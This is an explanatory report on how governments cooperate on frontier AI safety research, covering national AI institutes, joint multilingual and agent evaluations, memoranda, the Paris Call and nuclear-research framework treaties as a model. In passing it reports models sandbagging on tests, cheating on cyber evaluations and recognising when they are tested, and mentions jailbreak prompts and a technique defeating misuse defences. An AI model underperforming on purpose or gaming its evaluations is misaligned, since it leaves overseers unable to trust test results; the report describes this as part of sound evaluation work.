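# How governments can do frontier AI safety research together: agreements, funding, and access to models and secret findings

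## What governments would pool, and why they would do it together

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models, and a few also pay for research on keeping such models under human control. Each does most of this work alone. They could do more of it together by agreeing in writing who pays, who does the work and who may use the results, as states have done for decades in nuclear energy, physics, space and defence. This is more complicated for AI because private companies hold the most capable models and some of the testers' findings are secret.

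### Models, tests and research

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In late 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and work through long tasks on a computer, so testers cannot know beforehand everything it will be good at.

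A model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which a computer adjusts step by step during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, while some other developers publish theirs as "open-weight" models. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published a study that shows why it matters who has the weights. Its researchers examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which biologists use. The safeguard was to leave hazardous data out of the training material. It worked, but it might not survive further training by someone who has the weights.

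An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For a recent evaluation, UK AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team switched off the models' cyber safeguards to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, with a median run taking about 15 hours and costing $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

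Results of this kind are a lower bound on what the models can do. The testers thought the models could probably do more than they had shown, and the British government had expressed the same reservation three years earlier in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023).

*Alignment research* is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. One problem in the field is "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it could. In 2025, UK AISI studied this with an auditing game in which one team prepared models, some of which hid their ability, and a second team tried to identify them. The researchers used the game to compare ten detection methods. This work overlaps with evaluation, since nobody can rely on test scores from a model that may be sandbagging.

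### What a national AI institute does

Britain set up the first such body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to test new frontier models before and after release (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Its founding statement, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave its mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models, works with the companies to fix the problems it finds, briefs British and allied policymakers, and funds outside research. It also works on the science of evaluations, or how to measure a model's abilities accurately enough to base decisions on the results.

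The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). In November 2026 the Associated Press called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and put its budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

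UK AISI is not a licensing authority. Its findings and guidance are not binding, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out, so its influence depends on whether companies and ministers act on them.

### What the research is for

The two directors of UK AISI made the case for more research to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter dated 29 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that present safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

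Their worry begins with companies using current models to build the next ones. Inc. Russia (2026) summarised the letter's figures. Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of AI agent work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Any error those systems miss can then enter the next generation of models. This could happen well before research is fully automated, a stage Anthropic has not yet observed.

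The authors said they were "highly uncertain" about the pace. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are also the developers' own estimates. The letter is therefore weak evidence about dates, but it is stronger evidence about the state of safety techniques, where the institute can draw on three years of its own testing. According to the letter, nobody can yet show that the methods used to control today's models will work on much stronger ones, a gap that joint research would have to fill.

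### What can be pooled

Governments can pool six things, and it matters a lot which of them run out. Most of the examples below come from the AI Security Institute's own record of its work.

| Resource | Example | Does one state's use leave less for another? |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | International report on AI safety, backed by 30 nations | No |
| Test methods | Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software | No, unless test questions leak |
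| Staff | Transfers of experts under the UK–US partnership of 2024 | Yes |
| Computing power | Machines for long test runs | Yes |
| Money | The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund with several partners | Yes |
| Access to models | UK–US test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 | Partly |

Economists call the goods in the first two rows non-rival, meaning that one country's use of them leaves no less for others. Britain commissioned the international report and housed its secretariat at the institute, as the technology ministry, DSIT, told the MP Chi Onwurah, but people in other countries can read it without depriving readers in London. Test methods are also non-rival, except for the test questions. If the questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the test then measures memory. States can share the software freely while restricting access to the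 questions.

The access row is harder to classify. A copy of a weights file works as well as the original, so in that sense nothing is lost by sharing it. But every additional holder is another place from which someone could steal the file, and the developer's staff must support every team of testers. Access also ranges from sending a model questions to inspecting its weights.

### The legal forms

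States can arrange any of this through a handful of instruments, which differ mainly in whom they bind and under which law.

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. Each state that joins must carry it out and cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of "superintelligence" in September 2026, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* (2026).

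In US law, an *executive agreement* is an international agreement that the President makes without the two-thirds vote of senators present that the Constitution requires for a treaty. This makes little difference to the other country, because international law treats both as binding. The President still needs authority for the commitments, from the Constitution, an existing treaty or an act of Congress, and Congress must still provide any money.

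A *memorandum of understanding* is a written statement of intended cooperation that is normally not binding in international law. Whether it is binding depends on its wording and what the parties intended, not on its title. The UK–US partnership of April 2024, under which the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share findings, took this form. Ministries and agencies can sign and change these memoranda quickly.

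A *contract with a company* binds the company and the public body under some country's domestic law, and a court can enforce it. Governments need some arrangement of this kind because treaties bind states, and the model weights belong to firms. Many existing arrangements are looser than a contract. The British institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before and after release, and in classified settings. Edwards noted that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

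Making an agreement binding mainly makes it more durable, though it doesn't create a police force to enforce it. A new minister can let a memorandum lapse without breaking any law, but a state that breaks a treaty owes the other parties a remedy, and a state that wants to leave must follow the exit terms. A binding agreement can also settle matters that are too risky to leave to a statement of intent, such as who is liable for damage or how long a state must keep another's secrets.

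In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relied on unnamed sources quoted by Politico. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. Access had at least partly resumed by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Nothing in the voluntary agreements prevented the interruption. A binding agreement between Britain and the United States could have limited when the American government may make such a request, but only a separate obligation on Anthropic could have required the company to share its models.

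Treaty negotiations commonly run for years, and ratification adds to that. In Britain the government must as a rule lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Meanwhile, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months on UK AISI's tests. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), but he conceded that the world could not wait for that summit before acting. An agreement that names particular models or tests would be out of date before it entered into force, so any binding terms should cover matters that change slowly: money, liability, secrecy and rights to results.

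### The argument for pooling, and its objections

The case for joint work rests on four premises, and they are not equally strong.

The case for doing this research together starts from the claim that the results are useful to every government. Companies sell the same models in many countries, so a weakness that testers find in London also exists in Ottawa. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which the government presented in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), brought together two years of evaluations, and any other government could use the findings at no further cost to Britain.

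Some results could also help attackers or rival states, though. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that defeats the strongest defences against misuse. Defenders need to know about the technique, but attackers could use it too. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training, came out of alignment research and then helped turn raw language models into products that millions of people use. A state that shares a method like this with a rival may strengthen the rival's industry. Governments can still pool research, but they have to sort projects by what others could do with the results, and some research areas are much safer to open to rivals than others.

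The second premise is that each state, acting alone, will spend too little. Suppose a project costs £10 million and would be worth £3 million to each of five states. None of them will pay for it alone, since each would lose £7 million. Together they would gain £15 million, and if they split the cost equally, each would pay £2 million for something worth £3 million. In general, a project that costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* states is worth doing jointly but not singly whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

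By the same arithmetic, the project may still not happen, because a state that expects the other four to go ahead would rather contribute nothing and read the results. An agreement helps only if it makes each state's contribution depend on the others', for instance by taking effect only once enough states have committed money, or if it reserves some benefit for the states that pay.

Actual budgets also fit the model badly. Britain has no major developer but gives its institute eight times what the United States gives CAISI, though one would expect the country with the most at stake to spend the most. This comparison leaves out what other American agencies spend and what companies spend on their own safety work. Politics evidently matters as much as the size of the benefit. A joint fund could lower total spending if finance ministries treated it as a reason to cut national programmes.

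The third premise, that skill and access are concentrated in a few places, is the best supported. The companies are mostly American, the best-funded public institute is British, and a test like Zero Energy takes a specialist team months to build. Most governments could not assemble such a team soon at any price. But this concentration gives the partner with access the least reason to share it. States that all lack a model do not gain one by pooling their resources, and the events of September 2026 suggest that even a close ally can lose its priority for access.

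There are two partial answers. First, partners can offer something the holder lacks. The British and American institutes, for example, jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Second, much research can use open-weight models, which researchers can study without a company's permission. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is short enough for many questions about alignment, but too long for a government that wants to know what next month's release can do.

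The final claim is that duplicated tests waste the time of people who are hard to hire. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar complaint as developers, Raconteur reported. They submitted models to the British institute but objected that it and CAISI do not use standard methods.

But repeating research also helps scientists find mistakes, which are common in this field. UK AISI has shown that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the measured ability of the model. It has also found cheating, where a model gets its score in a way the testers did not intend, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a single shared laboratory set the limit too low or missed the cheating, every member government would receive the same wrong result.

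How much the two considerations conflict depends on what is repeated. The Zero Energy network took five months to build, and the median attempt cost $168, not counting staff time to read the records afterwards. Building the network twice would be wasteful, but a different team in a second country could run it again with its own settings at very little cost. That team would still inherit any faults in the software, so it may be worth paying for a second test that shares nothing with the first when governments mean to act on the findings.

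## Networks and memoranda between national AI institutes

Ten governments compare their methods of testing AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Some of their institutes also work in pairs under memoranda of understanding. In November 2026 a group of governments and companies issued the Paris Call, a declaration on using the network to make test results easier to compare. All of this cooperation is voluntary, and so far it has involved more sharing of methods than joint testing.

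### How the network came about

The network goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes and AI offices set up the network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy did, but they are not members in their own right.

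The members called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, and confirmed the change of name at a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time.

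The new name probably makes it easier for governments with different views of AI to stay in the network. Ministries that mainly want firms to adopt AI and ministries that fear it both need tests with repeatable results. The British and American governments describe the network in different terms. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said its mission was to build trust. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests there.

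The members have no treaty, and their public documents show no sign of a common budget. Each institute appears to pay for its own staff and computing, and each decides how much work to do.

### The joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its use of several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences between the institutes' methods affected the results, and the later exercises concentrated on that problem.

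Singapore led the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. They began with 699 English prompts, of which 251 were jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating these into the other nine languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

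Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Staff at the participating institutes also judged the answers in their own languages, and where they disagreed with the model, their judgment was final. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. They did this because the same model can give different answers depending on the software that runs it and the numerical precision of its weights.

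Safeguards worked slightly less well outside English, both in Mandarin and Japanese and in languages with little training material, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest, and those against intellectual property violations were the strongest. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

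These gaps are small for a test of this size. Three of the five harm categories had only 100 prompts each. If 80 of 100 answers are acceptable, that figure has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and the difference between two such figures has a margin of about 11 points. Using the same prompts in every language narrows the margin for a difference somewhat. Across all 699 prompts, that margin falls to about 4 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single category.

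The larger difficulty is that different people marked each language. If the Japanese annotators were stricter than the French ones, the models would look less safe in Japanese even if their answers were equally safe. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few annotators, that annotators sometimes changed their minds about the same answer, and that the reported scores come from one run per language. They also did not disclose which scores belonged to which model. That suits a study of methods, but a ministry could not use the results to choose between the two models.

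The exercise taught the institutes about making tests comparable. Literal translation was a poor basis for comparison. For example, an English name left in a Farsi prompt mixes languages, which can make the test less effective. The models also tended to refuse politely and indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a judge looking for a flat "no" could miss the refusal. Partly because of such cases, the institutes had to refine their definitions during the work, and they added a "not applicable" category for answers that did not fit. For later tests, they recommended rewriting prompts for each culture, trying several judge models and wordings, using more annotators and repeating the runs.

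In 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out a task in many steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged them. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the score depends on the tools and the test environment as well as the model. The institutes therefore treated the scores as secondary and studied how to run such a test.

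The human annotators could consult the judge models' verdicts while they worked. This presumably saved time, but people who have seen a verdict tend to lean towards it, so agreement between the annotators and the models is weaker evidence that the models can do the job alone.

Neither of the network's two most detailed studies lists an American participant, although the American institute had helped lead the first exercise and American companies build most of the leading models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of published exercises was still three as of November 2026, all from 2024 and 2025.

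Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten members did in these exercises. They distinguish authority over a test's design (its tasks, measures and scoring) from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, money and model access it needs). The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya marked answers in the earlier work, then wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. Its staff co-wrote the report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

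Dividing the work like this makes sense for a single exercise, since Kenya has Kiswahili speakers and Singapore has the testing software. The public record may also leave out some of what the members did, and Adan and colleagues accept that it does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Still, a network can catch a mistake by its leading institute only if another member has the machines, the model and the staff to rerun the test. Australia and Japan did some of this in the language exercise. Members that contribute only translations or tasks can challenge how a result is interpreted, but they cannot check the result themselves.

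### What the members have agreed in writing

The network has put more of its recent effort into guidance. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agree. For example, evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and consider different languages and cultures. Few scientists would object to these. The paper also lists five questions the members had not settled, such as how much evaluators should reveal about their methods.

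In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed a longer document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models built by others, and covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. Much of it is about making results comparable.

An institute comparing how much chemistry two models know should grade both sets of answers by the same criteria and with the same grader. The prompts do not always have to be identical, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of what the other knows. If the aim is to find the limit of each model's ability, evaluators should look for the prompt and settings that work best for each, then record what they changed, why, and what difference it made.

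An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises on a set of questions may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last set until they have finished adjusting.

This rule makes the final score less precise because fewer questions count towards it. A test with 100 questions might leave 25 for the final score. At a score of 50%, the margin of error on 25 questions is about 20 points either way, and two models would have to differ by about 28 points before evaluators could be fairly confident that one was better. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that the absolute number of questions matters more. Small specialist tests are common in fields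 where questions are expensive to write, and following the rule strictly could make their results almost useless.

The members also advise evaluators to look for errors that a headline score can hide. Evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, and note whether its safeguards were on. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested. They should also check whether the company or software serving the model has weakened it, for example by storing the weights at lower precision. The members refer to a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on logs, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026).

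The guidance leaves out much of what worries governments most. The members excluded agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. They also left out how to build a new test and interpret the results. Some of the advice applies to agents, but the document mostly does not cover a test like the British institute's Zero Energy network. The members have made agents the priority for their next round of guidance.

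The document refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated tests, for many details. NIST had already noted that the points agreed in February reflected much of CAISI's own work. The network is therefore partly a means of spreading American methods, which may help explain why the United States remains a member. The other members could also benefit if this leads to the standard methods that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for, though no member has to follow the guidance.

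Several members have since published answers to the open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. Canada argued for telling readers as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as test data on chemical weapons. France advised institutes with little time or money to first ask which decision a test could change, and to start with cheap tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. The remaining two questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how flexible report templates should be.

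### Three memoranda

Two institutes can agree on things that ten could not, such as exchanging staff or sharing access to a model. The governments' announcements of three memoranda give an idea of how much pairs of institutes have agreed to do.

| | US–UK, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | Canada–South Korea, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | None announced | None announced |
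| Information | Capabilities, risks and technical research | Capabilities and research findings | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations |
| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | Exchanges possible | None announced |
| Access to models | Sharing planned | None announced | None announced |
| Special subjects | A common approach to testing | Cyber attack and defence | Synthetic content |
| Money | None announced | None announced | None announced |

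The US–UK memorandum is the most specific. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* gives a goal of at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds shared access to models. The language is still loose, as the institutes "intend" to run the test and are "exploring" staff exchanges.

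In November and December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes went beyond what they had announced and published joint tests of two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies had given them early access to both models. Both tests covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then compared their findings. They did this without a binding agreement.

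It is less clear whether the two institutes still test models together before release. Both still test unreleased models, but each has its own agreements with the companies. Their known joint work from 2026 includes the paper on logs and the cyber test of Kimi K3, a model that was already public. If companies follow the White House's reported request to let American officials go first, the institutes will test one after the other and cannot compare findings in time to influence the release.

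The newer memoranda commit the institutes to less. Under the British agreement with Australia, signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026, the two institutes will share what they learn about frontier models and work on best practice, and they may exchange staff (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). The Canadian and Korean institutes agreed to exchange information, support compatible standards and consult regularly (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026)). Neither announcement mentions shared access to models. This is unsurprising because none of these governments can promise another country's institute access to an American company's model.

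Agreements between pairs of institutes also become harder to manage as their number grows. Ten members form 45 possible pairs, and Britain and Canada added another partnership in October 2026. If the terms differ, each institute has to track which findings it may share with whom. Britain might have to ask Washington before giving Australia a useful American result. One set of rules for the whole group would save the institutes much of this work, but they would first have to agree on the rules.

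### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), contains commitments for governments and companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

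The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and testing tools, with particular attention to cyber attacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of human control. They recognise that NAAIMES can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but they do not give it a mandate, a deadline or funding.

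They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, tools, risk assessments and results. This is the most practical part of the declaration, because an institute in Nairobi or Oslo that wants to know how a model performed must now search through company reports and the publications of several governments, each with its own format.

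A standard format alone will not make the results comparable, though. The joint tests showed that two scores can differ because of the translation, the judge or the computing environment. The repository would therefore need to include the settings and, where possible, the logs, as the July guidance recommends. The signatories would also have to keep the final test questions out of the repository, but the declaration does not provide for this.

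The developers' commitments are more cautious. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. That last condition leaves the present voluntary agreements unchanged, so a government that had no access to unreleased models before 9 November gained no right to it by signing. The developers also committed to disclose known risks and to keep a means of shutting down their models, including during training.

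The declaration remains open to new signatories, and the list grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By that date, only four of the ten members of NAAIMES had signed (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), and they cannot decide the network's work for the other six.

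The wording also differed between countries' versions. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits "verification". The difference matters because verification means checking whether others keep their promises. With a treaty, one party or organisation keeps an authentic text, so it is clear which version a government accepted.

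Critics focused on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, did not object to the declaration's contents. He told Global News that nobody is responsible for following up and that voluntary promises by the industry had failed before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA also said the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise to manage risk while one released a model that the other would have held back.

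BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raised a separate problem, that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November. The two criticisms are hard to address together, because adding penalties would probably make it harder to persuade governments that have not signed even a declaration without them. France itself did not join a September appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human control of the most advanced systems (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

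### What informality makes possible

Informal cooperation has advantages in a field that changes quickly. Three more states joined the Paris Call within about a day of the first list. The US–UK memorandum took effect immediately, and the two countries' institutes published their first joint test of a new model less than eight months later.

Joining also costs little. Kenya takes part in NAAIMES without the budget of the British institute, and it has gained experience designing tests for agents. Governments do not have to agree on regulation first. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A treaty with common duties would have forced states to address that disagreement openly.

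The United States is the best example of how uneven a member's participation can be in a loose network. It changed the name and purpose of its institute, now called CAISI, in 2025, is not listed among the participants in two joint tests, and did not sign the Paris Call. Yet CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego and has contributed much of the thinking behind the network's guidance. Stricter rules might have made the United States more committed, but they might just as easily have led it to leave.

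Methods also benefit from being easy to revise. In 2024 the institutes could not have known which details would matter most in comparing tests across languages or scoring an agent. They found out by running the tests. Binding rules written at the start might have committed them to practices they now advise against, such as literal translation and single runs.

These advantages are greatest for short projects in which each institute covers its own costs and can publish most of what it finds. If a partner leaves, it does little harm, because the others keep their own staff and results. It does much more harm when several governments are building something together. If one of three partners withdrew halfway through a two-year project, the others might lose a third of the money and have no agreed right to use its data or software. Money for joint research already comes through separate arrangements,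 such as the Alignment Project, because the network has no way to hold or award it. Governments that want to build test facilities together, or keep researchers on one problem for years, need partners who cannot simply stop taking part.

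## Framework agreements with project arrangements

Governments that want longer-lasting research partnerships often sign a *framework agreement*, a general treaty that sets common rules and leaves the work itself to narrower agreements. A clear example is the Generation IV International Forum, whose members study new types of nuclear reactor. They have worked under two such treaties, one from 2005 and its 2025 replacement. Both let a member leave at six months' notice. Members gain agreed rules on who may join, who signs for each government, and which parts of the work end when a partner leaves.

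### From a first meeting to the first projects

The forum began in January 2000, when American officials invited other countries to Washington to compare their research on advanced reactors. William Magwood, who later headed the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), recalled in World Nuclear News' *The international forum helping make advanced reactors a reality* that the visitors went home convinced they were duplicating each other's work.

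Nine countries signed a charter in July 2001, and Switzerland, Euratom (the European Union's atomic energy community), China and Russia joined them over the next five years. The charter was a political document that did not commit its signatories to spend money. The members compared reactor concepts from around the world and by December 2002 had chosen six, including gas-cooled, sodium-cooled and molten salt designs.

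Research could not start without a legal basis, mainly because the laboratories needed to know who could use their existing know-how and who would have rights to new inventions. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2005) describes the negotiations. Members had exchanged drafts without reaching agreement when, in November 2004, the United States, which chaired the forum, presented its own text and treated the main points as closed. The State Department also wanted to exclude bodies such as Euratom from deliberations in which their own member states took part. The Commission warned that the United Kingdom and France would not get permission to sign while that wording remained. The signing was delayed by two weeks, and the Commission offered a declaration on Euratom's role as a compromise. Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States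 signed on 28 February 2005.

France, Japan and the United States concluded the first agreement on a particular reactor type, the sodium-cooled fast reactor, in February 2006. The first project arrangements followed in 2007, also on sodium-cooled reactors. Members signed four more in 2009, according to the Generation IV International Forum's *2009 Annual Report* (2010). The forum's first joint project came about seven years after its first meeting and two years after the treaty. Legal drafting caused only part of the delay, because members also spent about two years choosing reactors.

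### Three levels of agreement

The OECD's *Framework Agreement for International Collaboration on Research and Development of Generation IV* contains the 2005 treaty, under which members make agreements on three levels. The 2025 treaty keeps this structure.

| Level | Who signs | What it settles | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | Governments and Euratom | Purpose, membership, implementing agents, withdrawal, expiry | Prevails over both lower levels |
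| System arrangement, one for each reactor type | One implementing agent for each member that takes part | Management, finance, background information, rights to results | Prevails over project arrangements |
| Project arrangement, one for each piece of research | Implementing agents, and other public or private bodies with approval | Tasks, cost, schedule, management, rights to results, reports, withdrawal | Gives way to both higher levels |

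A member does not have to join the work on every reactor. At the end of 2009, eight of the treaty's ten parties had signed the system arrangement for very-high-temperature reactors, but only Canada, Euratom and Japan had signed the one for reactors cooled by supercritical water. The United States took part in two of the four system arrangements, and the newest parties, South Africa and Russia, had not joined any. The main attraction of this design is that Canada, for example, could pursue a reactor without first persuading the United States to work on it.

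The order of precedence stops small groups from overriding the general rules. Suppose a system arrangement gives all its signatories the right to use certain test data, and a later project arrangement promises one company exclusive use of that data. The system arrangement prevails, and the other signatories keep their right.

The 2005 treaty states that the higher text prevails. The 2025 treaty instead requires governments to ensure that every lower agreement contains this rule. The new wording is safer because a company that signs a project arrangement is bound by the arrangement's clauses but is not a party to the treaty.

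### Agents, know-how, money and disputes

An *implementing agent* is the ministry, agency or laboratory that a government names to sign detailed agreements and carry out the work. The United States named its Department of Energy, and Switzerland named the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research laboratory. Japan named both an energy agency and a laboratory, but only one of a member's agents may sign a given system arrangement. Using implementing agents lets people who know the science negotiate the detailed agreements without putting each agreement through the treaty procedure.

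The system arrangement must also cover *background information*, meaning the knowledge, data or tools that a participant owned before the work began. Participants must agree how to protect it, who may use it and what they may disclose. They must also agree how to allocate intellectual property that the collaboration produces and how to resolve disputes about it. The treaties require terms on all these subjects but do not specify what the terms should be.

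Nuclear Engineering International criticised this soon after the 2005 signing. The treaty left open who would own jointly developed technology, and the second-tier agreements meant to settle the question did not yet exist. People in the industry generally expected ownership shares to depend on how much money each participant put in.

The criticism was fair, because a laboratory with valuable reactor designs could not tell from the treaty what it would have to share or what it would get back. But the members had discussed existing know-how and new inventions from the beginning, and insisting on settling the terms in the treaty might have delayed it further. The treaty for ITER, the international fusion reactor project, does set a rule. ITER's *Intellectual property* explains that an annex requires the members, under certain conditions, to license both background and new intellectual property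 to one another. ITER's members are building one machine together, so each needs rights to technology from all the others. Generation IV members share research but can design their own reactors, so they have less need for a single rule.

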